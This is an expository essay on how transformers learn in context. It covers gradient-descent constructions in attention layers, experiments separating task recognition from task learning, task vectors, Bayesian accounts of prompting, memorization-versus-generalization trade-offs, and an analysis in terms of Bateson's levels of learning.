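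An induction head is a minimal learner, because it just looks something up in the prompt and repeats it. Olsson and colleagues suggested that in large models the same circuits match tokens that are similar but not identical, which would let them complete more abstract patterns. Even then, their answers have to be close to something in the prompt. A stricter test of learning is a problem whose answer is not in the prompt and has to be calculated from the examples.

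### Linear functions

Linear functions provide such problems. Each problem has a hidden list of weights, w, and the correct output for an input x is w · x, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If w is (2, −1), the input (1, 1) gives 2 − 1 = 1. The prompt contains several inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input. The standard solution is least squares, which chooses the w that minimizes the sum of the squared errors on the examples.

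In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained transformers from scratch on problems of this kind, much as Hochreiter's group had trained a recurrent network. The transformers predicted the outputs of unseen linear functions about as accurately as least squares. They also learned small neural networks and decision trees from examples in the prompt, matching or beating methods designed for those tasks.

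These results show that a transformer can behave like a learner. They leave open whether any setting of its weights would make it run a known learning algorithm, whether training produces such weights, and whether ordinary pretraining on text does so. If it does, large language models use such an algorithm too.

### How one attention layer takes one gradient step

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a simple setting of the weights that works. To see why it does, start with gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared errors:

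loss = ½ Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ)²

slope with respect to w = Σ (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

If w starts at zero, the slope is −Σ yᵢxᵢ. One step downhill with a learning rate of 1 therefore gives w = Σ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x_q is

prediction = Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x_q)

An attention layer can compute this sum directly. It uses x_q as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value, so it multiplies each value by the fit between its key and the query and adds the results. The layer has to be linear, meaning it skips the usual step of converting the fits into positive weights that add to 1.

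Suppose the prompt contains two examples, (1, 0) with output 2 and (0, 1) with output −1, and the query is (1, 1).

| Key xᵢ | Value yᵢ | Key · query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Prediction | | | 1 |

The only weights that fit both examples are (2, −1). They also give 1 for the query, so the prediction is right. An induction head could not have made this prediction, because it could only have copied one of the outputs in the prompt, 2 or −1.

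One step is enough here because the two inputs are at right angles and have length 1. Suppose the second example were (1, 1) with output 1, which the same function produces. One step would give w = (3, 1) and a prediction of 4 for (1, 1), although the answer in the prompt is 1. Many smaller steps would bring w to (2, −1). A transformer can take these steps in successive layers, because each layer can also subtract from every yᵢ the part it has just accounted for, leaving the next layer to work on the remaining error. The learned w never appears in the network as a list of weights, only through its effect on the activations.

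Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved a similar result for transformers with ordinary attention. They built a gradient step from simple operations that each need only one layer, such as moving and multiplying entries. They also showed how a transformer could carry out ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large weights.

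In *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025) constructed a transformer that can predict any function in a class much broader than linear functions from noisy examples. It computes a fixed set of features of the input, then calculates their weights from the prompt. The possible error shrinks as the prompt gets longer and the transformer gets larger.

These proofs show that transformers can run learning algorithms, but mathematicians chose the weights, and training might never find them. Similarly, Duan and colleagues' recurrent networks could represent a better bandit strategy than the one they learned through reinforcement learning.

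### Small transformers that find the algorithm

von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples each. On 10,000 new problems, its predictions almost coincided with those of one gradient step. After the team corrected for differences of scale, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights performed equally well.

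The trained layer and gradient descent also both became much less accurate when the inputs were larger than in training, because a learning rate that suits small inputs overshoots on large ones. This shared weakness is strong evidence that the layer was running gradient descent, since there would be no reason to expect it in a different method with equally good answers.

A deeper transformer, with five linear attention layers, beat five steps of plain gradient descent and closely matched an improved version that also adjusts the inputs between steps. The match was looser for networks with ordinary attention. In all these experiments, each token held an input together with its output. When the two were in separate tokens, as they would be in text, a two-layer network was only as accurate as one gradient step. Its first layer had learned to join each input to its output, much like the lower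 head in an induction circuit.

Akyürek and colleagues asked which algorithm larger transformers with ordinary attention had learned. Good methods agree when the examples determine the answer, so the team also used prompts whose examples don't determine it. If the only example is (1, 0) with output 2, for instance, any weights of the form (2, anything) fit. For the query (0, 1), a method that copies the nearest example answers 2. Least squares conventionally takes the smallest weights that fit, which are (2, 0), so it answers 0.

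With eight input variables per problem, the best transformers' predictions stayed very close to those of least squares, even when the prompt had fewer than eight examples. A single gradient step and nearest-neighbor methods matched the transformers' predictions much less closely. When noise was added to the outputs, the transformers switched to ridge regression, with about the penalty that Bayes' rule gives for that amount of noise.

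The closest match also depended on the number of layers. Networks with one layer were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though not very close. Those with two to four layers resembled ridge regression, and those with eight or more resembled least squares. "Gradient descent" is therefore too narrow a name for what transformers learn to do on these problems.

To look for traces of the calculation, Akyürek and colleagues also froze a transformer and trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read particular quantities from its activations. The sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is needed for the first step of gradient descent, became readable around layer 7, and the least-squares weights around layer 12. This is the order in which one would calculate them. However, a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the transformer uses it to make its prediction.

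### Learning algorithms from next-token prediction

All these networks trained on prompts laid out as learning problems, but language models train on text that is not arranged this way. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) used a setup closer to how language models are trained. They trained transformers only to predict the next element in sequences generated by simulated systems. Within each sequence, a fixed rule turned each state into the next, and every sequence had its own rule.

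A network with one linear attention layer again learned to take a gradient step almost exactly. Training had also given it a good learning rate and good starting weights, as the outer loop of MAML does. As a sequence went on, the error of networks with three and seven layers of ordinary attention fell almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of an algorithm the team had derived in advance. They had tuned that algorithm to predict well, not to imitate the transformers, so the agreement is good evidence for their account. They called the learned procedure a mesa-optimizer, meaning an optimizer that training produces inside a model.

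The first layer of these networks joined each element to the one before it, as the lower head of an induction circuit does. The later layers fitted a linear rule to all the earlier pairs, whereas an induction head finds the most similar earlier element and repeats what came after it. Looking up the nearest match works badly when each element consists of many numbers, because close matches are then rare. Fitting a rule is much less affected by this problem.

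The team then gave the same transformers regression problems, which they had not been trained on. Their errors fell as the prompt supplied more examples, but they never became as accurate as a method designed for the task. Because the first layer joined every neighboring pair, it also joined each output to the next, unrelated input, so 20 examples would produce 20 true pairs and 19 false ones. The false pairs also made performance dip slightly before it improved. Researchers had seen the same early dip in large language models but could not explain it. False pairs may cause it there too, but the team did not test this in a language model.

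### The objection from real language models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argued that none of this shows what large language models do. The regression networks were trained on exactly the kind of task they were later tested on. The hand-built weights also differ from those of real models. In the 2022 construction, a model the size of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B would have more than 99.99% of its key and query weights equal to zero, but far fewer of LLaMA's actual weights are near zero.

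The argument from zeros is weak. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that many different weights can produce the same algorithm, because only certain products of the weight matrices matter. A network could therefore have few zeros and still make the same calculation.

Shen and colleagues make a better argument, based on order. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples adds up their contributions, so their order doesn't matter. The team gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, and its output probabilities changed considerably. The probabilities varied more across orders than they did when the team fine-tuned the model on the same examples, even with fine-tuning methods that are somewhat sensitive to order.

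They also compared the two ways of learning on four language tasks, either putting up to eight examples in LLaMA's prompt or fine-tuning it on the same examples. The prompted and fine-tuned models ranked different tokens as likely, and the prompted model was usually more accurate. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave an accuracy of only 36% to 49%. Fine-tuning on 512 gave 65% to 75%, comparable to the prompted model's accuracy with a handful.

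This is good evidence against other researchers' claim that reading a prompt amounts to fine-tuning the language model by gradient descent, but much weaker evidence against learning in general. Monkeys and people are also sensitive to the order of their experiences, and a learner with useful prior knowledge needs fewer examples. Von Oswald and colleagues' claim was also about a small model within the activations, not the whole language model. Shen and colleagues tried to test this version too, by fine-tuning only parts of single layers, but they acknowledged that they couldn't search all the possible parts. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis.

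### Prompts as changes of weights

Later work has found an exact sense in which a prompt acts like a change in the weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, considered a layer in which the attention output goes into a feedforward network, whose first operation is to multiply it by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output without the prompt and a′ the output with it. The network would give the same result without the prompt if W changed by

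ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

where aᵀ is a laid out as a row and |a| is its length. If all these quantities are single numbers, with W = 2, a = 4 and a′ = 5, then ΔW is 0.5. With the prompt, the network computes 2 × 5 = 10, and without it, the changed network computes 2.5 × 4 = 10. In the general case, many changes to W would work, and the formula gives the smallest.

Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never calculates this change. The formula holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network. They show that the changes made as each token arrives can be written as gradient descent, but point out that this is true of any series of changes, given a suitable loss. The formula alone is therefore not evidence that a transformer learns from its prompt.

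Experiments on transformers trained for linear regression compared the implied weight changes with those made by fine-tuning on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced error on new inputs at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. This supports the earlier finding that training on regression produces something like gradient descent.

The formula also shows one way in which a prompt differs from fine-tuning. The weight change that a prompt implies depends on the query, so the same prompt is equivalent to a different set of weights for each new input, whereas fine-tuning produces one set for all inputs. In a one-layer transformer, a single weight change for all queries, calculated from up to 100 sample queries, came close to the effect of the prompt. If no single change can match that effect exactly, we would expect prompting and fine-tuning to give different outputs, as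 Shen and colleagues found.

Other theorists have since removed some of the simplifications. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every position in the prompt, to later layers and to layer normalization, a standard operation. Like Dherin and colleagues, they tested their theory only on simple regression tasks, and they left large models for later work. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with ordinary attention may learn to classify examples by a related form of gradient descent.

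Olsson and colleagues got their best evidence by removing attention heads, and a similar intervention could test whether large language models fit rules to their prompts. Researchers would first have to find activations that hold a large model's current estimate of a rule, as Akyürek and colleagues' probes did in small transformers. They could then replace that estimate with a different one without changing the prompt. If the model's answers to new inputs changed to fit the new rule, it would be using the estimate, not just repeating the closest example.

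## Evidence that the prompt picks out a task already learned

A language model that completes "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:" with "maison" learned the French words in pretraining, and the two examples in the prompt only show that the user wants a translation. Much of what looks like learning from the prompt in large language models could be task recognition of this kind, in which the prompt only selects among tasks the model learned in pretraining.

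### Bayesian inference over known tasks

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned this idea into a theory. One of their examples is a prompt that reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", which GPT-3 most often continues with "Polish". They trace the ability to the way documents hang together. A short biography usually moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that predicts its next word well must infer from the earlier words what kind of document it is reading. Xie and colleagues call this hidden kind a concept. Given a prompt, the model makes the same inference and continues as if it were reading one more document of that kind:

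probability of an output = sum over concepts of (probability of the output under the concept × probability of the concept given the prompt)

If a wrong concept makes each example in the prompt half as likely as the right one does, ten examples cut its odds against the right one by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The monkeys in Levine's model also brought a few hypotheses to each problem, but it took hundreds of problems for reward to strengthen the right one. A language model that already has the right priors can choose between hypotheses within a few lines.

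However, a prompt joins examples in ways that ordinary documents don't. A biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such joins could mislead the model about the concept. Xie and colleagues proved that with enough examples the model still makes the best possible predictions, as long as each example gives more evidence about the concept than the joins take away. Longer examples therefore help. The proof assumes that the model has fitted its pretraining data perfectly and that the prompt's concept was in those data.

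One test of the theory used artificial text. Small transformers were pretrained on 1,000 documents generated from five concepts, each a random process that produced sequences of tokens. The transformers then did better with more examples and with longer ones. They failed to learn from examples when the pretraining text came from a single concept or contained every possible transition between tokens in random order. They also failed when the prompts came from five new concepts, so these networks could pick out a task they knew but could not learn a new one.

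### Wrong labels that do little harm

If the examples in a prompt mainly identify a task, their answers need not be right. A list of film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative", looks like sentiment classification even when many marks are wrong. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, including GPT-3, 16 examples from each of up to 26 datasets and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Scores fell by no more than 5 points for nearly all the models, and the average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

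Other changes did more damage. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label. Giving inputs without labels, or labels without inputs, was about as bad as giving no examples, or worse.

Random labels reduced performance least, by under one point, in a model called MetaICL. Its developers had trained it further on many datasets, laid out as examples in a prompt, to make it better at learning from examples. Min and colleagues suspect that this outer loop of training instead led the model to rely on simpler clues, such as the format and the set of possible labels, because these are easier to use than the pairing of inputs with labels.

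Averages hide some large effects. On a dataset of financial news, random labels lowered one model's score by nearly 14 points. Some of the models were also no better than guessing on many datasets even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their scores much. *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) found that random labels hurt significantly on almost every dataset when the examples resembled the test question. We would expect this if the model partly copies the label of the most similar example, much as an induction head copies a token.

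### Reversed labels

Reversed labels, unlike random ones, contain a rule to learn. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) swapped the labels in every example, so that good reviews became "negative" and bad ones "positive". Answers were scored by the true labels, so a model that followed the prompt would fall below 50%. Small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, not far from the score of about 10% it would have got by reversing every answer.

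The model gave up what pretraining had taught it, which looks like learning, but task recognition can produce the same result. Suppose a model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that sentiment labels have their usual meaning, and each reversed example is nine times likelier if the labels have been swapped. Each reversed example then divides the odds by nine.

| Reversed examples read | Odds that the labels have their usual meaning | Probability |
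|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.14 to 1 | 12% |

The model answers normally after two examples and gives the opposite answers after three. It had both hypotheses from the start, although an observer would think it had learned a new task from the third example. It could easily have learned the second hypothesis in pretraining, since people write sarcastically, mislabel things and play games of opposites.

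The same arithmetic can explain the small models. Suppose a small model gets much less evidence from each example, so that a reversed label is only 1.1 times as likely if the labels have been swapped as if they haven't. Wei and colleagues gave 16 examples of each class, or 32 in all, which would change the odds by a factor of about 21. The model would still favor the usual meaning by nearly 5 to 1, and would seem to ignore the prompt.

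In another experiment, the team replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar". These words have no usual meaning, so the odds start at about 1 to 1, and the same weak evidence brings them to 21 to 1 in favor of the right assignment. A model can therefore fail with reversed labels but succeed with meaningless ones. Google's PaLM models showed this pattern after fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions. They got better with "foo" and "bar" (by 9.6 points for the smallest model), but with reversed labels they never fell below the guessing level, as a model following the examples would. A PaLM model without this fine-tuning went as low as 31%. Fine-tuning seems to have improved the models' use of examples and strengthened their prior even more.

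Experiments in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) also point to a strong prior. Models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, even with the longest prompts tested. A learner with no expectations about the labels would do equally well with both.

### Separating recognition from learning

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tried to measure task recognition and task learning separately on 16 classification datasets. Ordinary prompts allowed both, while prompts with random labels allowed only task recognition. To measure task learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, randomly reassigned for each question.

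Recognition improved little with larger models or more examples. The smallest GPT-3 model already scored about 10 points above chance with eight random-label examples. Scores with abstract labels started lower but rose with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and a 66-billion-weight model from Meta did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones. Min and colleagues had run most of their experiments on smaller models, which may be why they saw so little sign of learning.

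A model given abstract labels may still be recognizing a task it already knows. If it can already tell good reviews from bad ones, it only has to find out which kind goes with "0" and which with "1". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that large models may be mapping the examples back to concepts from pretraining, and that this could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

### Task vectors

If the prompt only has to identify a task, the model should be able to compress all its examples into something like the task's name. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for such a summary in seven language models. For a task such as naming the color of a fruit, they did the following:

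1. They gave the model examples such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green", followed by a dummy question, "Plum →".
2. They copied the activations at the last arrow from a middle layer. They called this list of numbers a task vector.
3. They gave the model a new question, "Corn →", without any examples, and put the task vector in place of its activations at the arrow.

Over 18 simple tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities, models given a task vector instead of examples kept around 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither, they reached only 10% to 20%. The vector came from a prompt with a different question, and the layers that used it never saw the examples, so the vector must have held most of what the model had gained from the examples.

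The team then gave a model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. Given examples of turning verbs into the past tense and the vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. When the team translated the vectors into words, the top ten for French-to-English translation included "English", although the word appeared nowhere in the prompt.

Eric Todd and colleagues made a similar discovery in the same year. They traced the task information to a few attention heads and summed the heads' outputs into what they called a function vector. Inserting this vector could trigger the task even in ordinary prose. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, corrupted the examples in a prompt for Meta's Llama-3-8B. Restoring about 70 of the 4,096 dimensions of the model's activations then recovered 78.8%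 of the lost accuracy, while restoring all the other dimensions recovered none. An inserted vector can steer a model even if the model doesn't normally use it, but that is less likely here because restoring the other dimensions, or random sets of the same size as the 70, failed to recover the accuracy.

These experiments show that a task takes up little space in the activations. They don't show that the model knew the task beforehand, because a newly learned rule can be compact too. For example, the hidden weights (2, −1) in a regression problem are only two numbers. Hendel's tasks happened to be ones the models had certainly seen in pretraining.

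A single vector also can't hold every task. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like one example, blended from all the examples in the prompt. In the regression setting, one gradient step on a single example (x, y) gives the prediction

prediction = y (x · x_q)

for a new input x_q. Here y is a list of numbers, and whatever the input, the prediction is some multiple of it. That is enough for a rule that runs one way. A rule that turns a into b and also b into a needs outputs in two different directions, which one example can't provide. Dong and colleagues built tasks that this limit makes unsolvable and found that task vectors did fail on them in real language models. Inserting several vectors into prompts that already had examples improved performance on a range of tasks.

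### Do the predictions obey Bayes' rule?

A Bayesian prediction must equal the average of the predictions that could follow the next observation, weighted by how likely each is. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and researchers can test for it without knowing the prior. Suppose a model has read some tosses of a coin and gives heads a 60% chance on the next one. If heads would raise its estimate to 70%, tails must lower it to 45%, because 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%. If tails would lower it only to 55%, the average would be 64%, and the estimate could be expected to rise before the next toss gave any reason for it to.

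In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes tested several large language models on simple sequences to see whether their predictions had the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must have on such data. The models violated it, and their uncertainty did not shrink with more data in the way Bayes' rule requires. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

Their test is evidence against exact Bayesian inference in problems where the order of the data doesn't matter. Pretraining on text may reasonably lead a model to treat order as informative, since documents change subject and people rarely write down coin tosses without a reason. The model could then apply Bayes' rule correctly to an unsuitable prior and still fail the test. Rearranging the same four examples also changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' transformers by 10 to 40 points, although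 in theory they should approximate Bayesian inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still uses a Bayesian model for large language models, and extends it to cases in which researchers change the activations directly.

### Few training tasks or many

Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's pretraining text, so it is hard to tell whether a test task is new. In small experiments, researchers choose the tasks, so they can distinguish a model that has stored them from one that has learned a general method.

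Suppose a network trains on only two urns of colored balls, one with 90% black balls and the other with 10%. A memorizing predictor infers which urn the balls come from. A generalizing predictor allows for any share of black balls and uses the counting formula for bandits, (black + 1)/(draws + 2). After one black ball, the memorizer assigns a probability of 82% to another black ball, and the generalizer assigns 67%. The memorizer's prediction is better for the two training urns.

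If 60 of 100 balls drawn from a new urn are black, the generalizer predicts 61/102, or about 60%. The memorizer can choose between only two urns, and 20 more black balls than white ones make the 90% urn likelier by a factor of 9²⁰. It therefore predicts 90% with near certainty, and more draws from the new urn would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

Allan Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that the number of training tasks determines how a transformer makes predictions. They trained transformers on linear regression, drawing each task's hidden weights from a fixed list. With a short list, the transformers behaved as if they had memorized it. Above a certain length, they behaved like ridge regression and could solve problems whose weights were not on the list. The variety of training problems had mattered for monkeys too. Too little variety may also explain why Xie and colleagues'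 transformers, trained on five concepts, could not learn new ones.

### Strategies that appear and fade

The amount of training also matters. Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers trained on a classification task first learned to use the labels in the prompt, then gradually lost this ability as training continued and came to rely on answers stored in their weights. Testing only the finished network would miss the earlier ability to learn from the prompt.

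Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both findings with a single trade-off. They treat training itself as Bayesian inference, in which the network weighs a memorizing predictor against a generalizing one:

log odds of memorizing = γ N^(1 − α) ΔL − C

N is the amount of training and ΔL is the memorizer's advantage in predicting the training tasks. C is a penalty for the memorizer's greater complexity, because it has to store every task while a generalizer needs only a short rule. The constants γ and α describe how quickly a network learns from data.

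At the start N is small, so the penalty dominates and the network generalizes. With invented values of γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and C = 10, the two sides balance at N = 10,000, after which the network increasingly memorizes. If a longer list of tasks doubles C, the balance point moves to 40,000. A longer list also usually reduces ΔL, which delays memorizing further. With enough tasks, the network may not reach the balance point in any practical amount of training.

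Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on urns, linear regression and classification. In each setting they fitted three constants, then predicted the transformers' outputs across many combinations of training time and number of tasks, including combinations they had not used for fitting. In linear regression the predictions accounted for 97% of the variation on average. Networks with larger feedforward layers also memorized more, as if they penalized complexity less. The theory covers sequences from the training tasks in settings where two strategies explain nearly all of the transformers' behavior, and language models probably have many more strategies.

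In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found evidence that task recognition and task learning also compete in language models during pretraining, and that stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning. By combining two small models adaptively, they outperformed a single model with more than twice as many weights.

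### Four circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, examined the internals of small two-layer transformers to see how they carry out each strategy. The tasks were ten-state Markov chains, random processes in which a fixed table gives the probability of each next state from the current one. The team found four circuits.

| Circuit | What it takes from the prompt | Where it gets the probabilities |
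|---|---|---|
| Simple counting | How often each state occurs | The prompt |
| Simple recognition | How often each state occurs | Tables stored in the weights |
| Statistical induction head | Which states followed earlier occurrences of the current one | The prompt |
| Task recognition head | An average over all pairs of neighboring states | Tables stored in the weights |

Every network started with simple counting. With fewer than about 94 training chains, it moved on to simple recognition and then gradually to the task recognition head. With more, it abruptly formed an induction head and could then predict chains it had not been trained on. Between about 94 and an estimated 7,000 chains, the network eventually lost this ability and switched to stored tables. Above 7,000, the researchers expect the induction head to last indefinitely.

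The lower threshold depends on whether the network memorizes the chains before it forms an induction head. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains, while an induction head takes about the same time to form however many there are. Slowing the learning of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold, and speeding up memorizing by telling the network which chain it was reading raised it tenfold. The upper threshold seems to be a limit on storage, since it depended mainly on the size of the task vector and on the part of the network that turns the vector into probabilities.

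In the task recognition head, the average over pairs works as a task vector. When the team replaced the vector from one chain with the vector from another, the network's predictions followed the second chain. Hendel and colleagues ran the same experiment on language models, but here the researchers knew that the vector held the network's estimate of which stored chain it was reading, not the chain's probabilities.

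However, Gibson and colleagues found that a simplified version of the same design can also generalize. With a large enough vector and enough chains in training, the vector could carry the probabilities themselves, so the network predicted new chains without an induction head. A task vector in a language model could therefore reflect either recognition or learning.

### Does inference over enough tasks become learning?

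The generalizing predictor is also Bayesian, but it considers every possible urn instead of a list of two. Ridge regression is likewise the Bayesian answer when the hidden weights could be any numbers around zero. So the transformers that fitted rules to their prompts were also inferring a task, from an infinite family, and it is misleading to treat inference and learning as alternatives. Wurgaft and colleagues similarly argue that the generalizing strategy is Bayesian, because it is the best one for the wider family from which the training tasks came. Some researchers had called it non-Bayesian because it is not the best one for the tasks on the training list.

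A memorizer uses a few bits of information from the prompt to choose among tables stored in its weights, while a generalizer gets the table itself from the prompt. For simple tasks, the two are hard to tell apart if the memorizer has stored enough tables. A network that had stored 1,000 urns, with shares of black balls spaced evenly from 0% to 100%, would always have one within about 0.05 percentage points of a new urn, so its predictions for that urn would be nearly perfect.

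For more complicated tasks, the list of possible tasks would be too long for any network to store. A Markov chain with ten states has 90 probabilities that can vary independently. Even if each could take only two values, there would be 2⁹⁰ chains, more than 10²⁷. A network that predicts arbitrary new chains well must be estimating the probabilities from its prompt, and that should count as learning.

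Much of what language models do probably falls between these extremes. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might break a concept into parts, such as a meaning and a format, and so handle combinations it was never trained on. Classifying reviews as "foo" and "bar" fits this description, because the model learns the distinction in pretraining and gets its link to the labels from the prompt. A thousand known distinctions and a thousand ways of expressing them would give a million tasks, most of them absent from any training text. Such a model would still fail on a task whose parts were new.

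Wei and colleagues asked language models to classify long lists of numbers by a linear rule, with meaningless labels, and only sufficiently large models beat chance. The models are very unlikely to have learned the rule's particular weights in pretraining. The result shows that large models use the pairing of inputs with labels on a new problem, but not that they fit a rule to it, because a model could also beat chance by copying the label of the most similar list.

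## Which of Bateson's levels pretraining, fine-tuning and in-context learning occupy

A language model's answers change from example to example while its weights stay the same, whether it fits a new rule to its prompt or picks out one it already knows. Bateson held that even simple devices show Learning 0, so instead of asking whether machines can learn, he asked "what level or order of learning does a given machine achieve?" For language models there are three reasonable answers.

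### Learning 0, I or II

One answer puts in-context learning at Learning 0 and training at Learning I. Learning 0 covers any response that trial and error can't correct, and Bateson's examples include electronic circuits whose connections are "soldered in". A model with frozen weights fits this description. If it answers a prompt wrongly, it is just as likely to give that answer when a user enters the same prompt in a new conversation. Bateson also put von Neumann's ideal player at Learning 0, even though it randomizes and responds to earlier moves, much as models usually choose their words partly at random and respond to earlier lines of the prompt. Training does correct errors. Gradient descent revises the model's choices from a fixed list of tokens, which is almost the definition of Learning I.

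This answer places Bateson's own examples a level lower than he did. If the two-loop theory of the prefrontal cortex is right, an experienced monkey solves a new problem through brain activity, without changing the connections between its brain cells. Its switch from the thimble to the bottle cap on trial 2 would then be Learning 0, and learning to switch, over hundreds of problems, would be Learning I. But Bateson cited Harlow's monkeys as a case of Learning II.

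The examples in a prompt can also be treated as trials. Improvement from the first example to the tenth is then Learning I, and pretraining, which determines how the model interprets a prompt, is Learning II. Task recognition fits this view well, because the model selects among tasks learned in pretraining. Even a model that reverses its answers when the prompt's labels are swapped may only be selecting another of those tasks.

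A software developer's blog post, *Five levels of learning* (2019), applies the levels to ordinary programs. A service that handles each request without storing anything is at Learning 0. An application that recognizes a returning user is at Learning I, and changing which data the application stores is Learning II. In the usual chatbot design, the network stores nothing between turns, and the application resends the whole conversation with each new message. The network alone is therefore at Learning 0, but the network and the stored conversation together are at Learning I.

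The last answer moves everything up a level. If a model gets better at using examples as it works through several tasks in one prompt, then Learning II can happen within the prompt. Pretraining, which gave the model this ability, must then be at a higher level.

### Improvement across tasks in one prompt

In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) looked for this kind of improvement in GPT-3. Their prompts described five machines, each using a different straight-line rule to turn an input number into an output. The model predicted outputs for five inputs per machine, and each prompt included the earlier inputs and their correct outputs. In one prompt, for example, inputs of 52 and 18 had given −209 and −138, and the model had to predict the output for 60. The line through those two points gives about −226.

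GPT-3 started with a strong bias toward rising lines with positive values, so the team used falling lines, with an average slope of −2 and an average intercept of −100. Over 100 runs, errors fell both from trial to trial and from task to task. To track the model's bias, the team had it generate outputs for a new machine. After two tasks, it generated falling lines with negative values, and after three, the intercepts had moved toward −100.

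The model had changed its expectations about a kind of problem, which fits Bateson's definition of Learning II. The results are weaker evidence that it learned faster within each new task. Suppose the first input for a new machine is 60. A model that expects the output to be about equal to the input would guess 60 and miss by about 280 on average. One that has learned what the lines have in common would guess −220 and typically miss by about 60. All of this gain comes before the model has seen any examples from the new machine. Harlow's monkeys could only guess on trial 1, so their gains had to come from better use of feedback. The team's statistical test also had separate terms for trial and task but none for their interaction, so it shows that errors were lower in later tasks, not that they fell faster. In a further experiment with 42 real datasets, most of the improvement was in the first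 guess.

An experiment with pairs of slot machines gives better evidence. GPT-3 played ten rounds in each of five casinos. Its estimate of a machine's average payoff was 545 points before the first casino and 6.5 by the end, much closer to the true average of zero. It also came to rely more on the difference between the two machines' estimated payoffs, and after four casinos it did as well as a strategy of always choosing the machine that looked better. This change in how GPT-3 turned evidence into choices fits Bateson's definition of Learning II as a change in the process of Learning I. The improvement was modest, since the estimated effect of task number was about a seventh of that of trial number. GPT-4 also improved across tasks on the real datasets but did slightly worse than GPT-3.

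### What counts as the same context

The three answers agree about what the model does. They differ over which situation they treat as happening again.

| What recurs | In-context learning | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| The whole prompt | Learning 0: the same prompt gives the same chances of each answer | Learning I |
| One question within a prompt | Learning I: answers improve from example to example | Learning II |
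| One task within a prompt | Learning II: later tasks go better than earlier ones | Learning III, if it improved this ability |

Bateson thought that animals divide up their own experience, which would settle the choice of unit. A frozen model has one such division built in. Unless the application adds a memory, every conversation starts from the same weights with nothing carried over, so two identical prompts put the model in exactly the same state. A dog that hears a buzzer twice is never in the same state both times. The whole prompt is therefore a more natural unit for a language model than a whole life history is for an animal, which strengthens the case for Learning 0.

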